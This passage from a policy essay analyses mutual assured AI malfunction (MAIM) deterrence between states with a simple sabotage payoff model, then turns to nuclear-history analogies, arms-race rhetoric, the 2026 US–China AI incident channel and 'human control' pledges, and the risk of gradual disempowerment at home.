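| B sabotages A, whether or not A was making a bid | −4 | −2 |

B would rather pay 2 for sabotage than lose 10, so its threat is credible. But B has to notice in time. If *p* is the chance that B notices the bid and stops it, A can expect

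$$-4p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 14p$$

This is negative, and A holds back, only if *p* is above 71 per cent.

B could also strike before it knows what A is doing. Let *q* be the probability, in B's view, that A has a secret bid under way. Striking now costs B 2 for certain. If B waits and there is a bid, it loses 2 when it stops the bid in time and 10 when it doesn't. Striking first is therefore better for B when

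$$q\,\big(2p + 10(1-p)\big) > 2, \qquad\text{that is}\qquad q > \frac{2}{10-8p}$$

| Chance that B stops a bid in time (*p*) | What A can expect from a bid | What A does | Suspicion (*q*) above which B strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.2 | Holds back | 56% |
| 50% | +3 | Makes its bid | 33% |
| 20% | +7.2 | Makes its bid | 24% |

Poor visibility therefore encourages both a bid by A and a first strike by B. When B has only an even chance of stopping a bid, A gains by trying, which gives B good reason to be suspicious. B also needs less suspicion before striking first looks better than waiting, so it may attack a country that was doing nothing unusual.

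The ability to retaliate discourages a first strike, as it does under MAD, but here it also protects the state that is trying to get ahead. Suppose A could respond to sabotage in a way that left B worse off by 12 instead of 2. B would then rather lose the race than attack, so A could make its bid safely. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither can count on being able to bomb the other's data centres with little harm to itself.

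A's fear of losing control also matters. If A doubted that it could control a superintelligence, and so valued a successful bid at 2 instead of 10, a slightly better than one-in-three chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. Convincing governments that superintelligence is dangerous to whoever builds it might do more for peace than improving sabotage.

### Objections and replies

Critics of MAIM soon made similar points. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that states could easily misjudge each other's progress. They might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or see one where there was none. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that the paper's red line, AI research running almost without people, might come too late for anyone to act on. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone.

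Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied later that year that deterrence has never required perfect information. They argued that a state considering a bid would have to worry about being caught even if its rivals could see only part of what it was doing. They also thought the alternatives were worse. The example above partly supports their first argument, since B can deter A without certainty. But B needs much better than even odds, and neither side can calculate them.

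The history of nuclear sabotage may be a better guide to MAIM than MAD is, because both sabotage and MAIM involve attacking a rival's project before it is complete. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. Later attacks were much larger. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not yet succeeded. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter those attacks.

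This record suggests that sabotage can delay a project, perhaps usefully, without ending it for good. Sabotage also gives the victim a reason to hide its next project better, which would lower *p* for everyone.

### Does talk of an arms race help to start one?

An arms race is usually defined as a contest in which rival states increase their military strength unusually fast in response to each other. The analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that AI didn't fit this definition, partly because it took up only a small share of defence budgets. Most of the money still comes from private investors. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, blames the present rush on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping the AI boom might,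 so investors have a reason to keep it going even if Washington and Beijing end their rivalry.

But the competition isn't just an American invention. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, as Martin and Halina note, and Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up. It is harder to tell whether governments make the competition more dangerous by talking of an arms race.

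The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in 2024 that the commission had presented little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. The introduction to the commission's executive summary mentions AI only once, as the last of several industries that China subsidises. Kuiken's argument doesn't depend on evidence of a race. He told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. On that assumption, no report about China could be reassuring. If Chinese officials reason the same way, each government will see the other's preparations as confirming its fears.

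The original Manhattan Project is also a warning. The fear of a German bomb may have been reasonable, but Germany wasn't close to building one, and the effort to beat it led to an arms race with the Soviet Union, which soon had a bomb of its own.

Mallory Stewart, a former American arms control official, told Angry Planet that she worries about arms racing combined with a move away from regulation, which she expects to worsen all the other problems of AI. The two tend to go together because a government that believes second place means defeat will see most safety rules as delays. This doesn't prove that the phrase "Manhattan Project" causes the race. Politicians may use it because they already want to compete, or because it helps them ask for money, though it hasn't persuaded Congress much in the case of the Genesis Mission.

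The study *Apocalyptic imaginaries* examines how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, and finds that they present both technologies either as superweapons that could cause catastrophe or as essential to national survival. It also finds two recurring ideas, that these weapons are exceptional and that someone can control them. The study concludes that such talk increasingly favours managing the risks and limiting the spread of the technology over disarmament or bans. This is plausible, because governments that see a weapon as both terrible and indispensable will want to keep it away from others. But an analysis of language can't easily separate the effect of the words from the effect of the interests of the states that use them.

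Tooze, by contrast, objects that the Manhattan Project comparison is comforting. People remember that the project succeeded and that the West won the Cold War, which gives the story a happy ending, and they talk less about Hiroshima.

### Hotlines and guardrails

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments also began to borrow from the more cautious side of nuclear history. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

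In the example above, such a channel would work by reducing suspicion. Suppose B has an even chance of stopping a bid and sees something strange at one of A's data centres, which raises its suspicion to 40 per cent, enough for a first strike. If a convincing explanation from A lowers that to 20 per cent, B does better to wait. B has to be able to check the explanation, since A would also say that all was well if it were lying.

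Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement mentioned this.

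Even a written promise would need clearer terms. Lin, quoted by the Modern War Institute, points out that it is often unclear whether phrases like "humans in the loop" cover assessing early warnings as well as deciding to fire. A group of Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in July 2025 asked more specifically that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons and that leaders get more time to judge whether a warning is reliable.

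Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons have a better chance than traditional arms control. Armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so a rule agreed now wouldn't go out of date as quickly as the models do. Much of the testing of commercial AI is already public, so negotiators can refer to it without revealing military secrets. Meanwhile, states are struggling to maintain the nuclear arms control that some people want to copy for AI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference to review the Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement.

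### Winning abroad, losing at home

The arms race and the hotline both concern what two governments might do to each other, and have little to do with what AI does inside each country. A ruler whose police and army consisted of obedient machines would fully satisfy a standard of "human control", because it doesn't specify which humans.

A race also encourages governments to choose policies that could speed up gradual disempowerment. A government that wants to get ahead will encourage its companies and ministries to adopt AI quickly, and rules that keep people in their jobs will seem to help its rival. The country could beat China by the usual measures of the race and still end up with most of its citizens economically unnecessary.

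The Genesis order promises higher productivity and requires an annual report on computing, partnerships, discoveries and the training of student researchers. The report doesn't have to cover who loses work or how the gains are shared. The order does partly address the sharing of gains by telling the department to set rules for who owns the discoveries. Companies' contributions may also make laboratories dependent on them. A laboratory that builds its methods around a company's free model may find it hard to switch if the company begins to charge or changes what the model will do.

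Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI with the electrical grid. The grid grew piece by piece, mostly through private companies, amid long disputes over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison is less rousing, but it raises questions about ownership, price and access that the Manhattan Project comparison leaves out.

States must also decide who at home commands the technology, and decisions made in wartime can last. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express authority. He was restraining his generals, probably rightly. More than eighty years later, presidents still have that authority and need no one else's agreement to use it.
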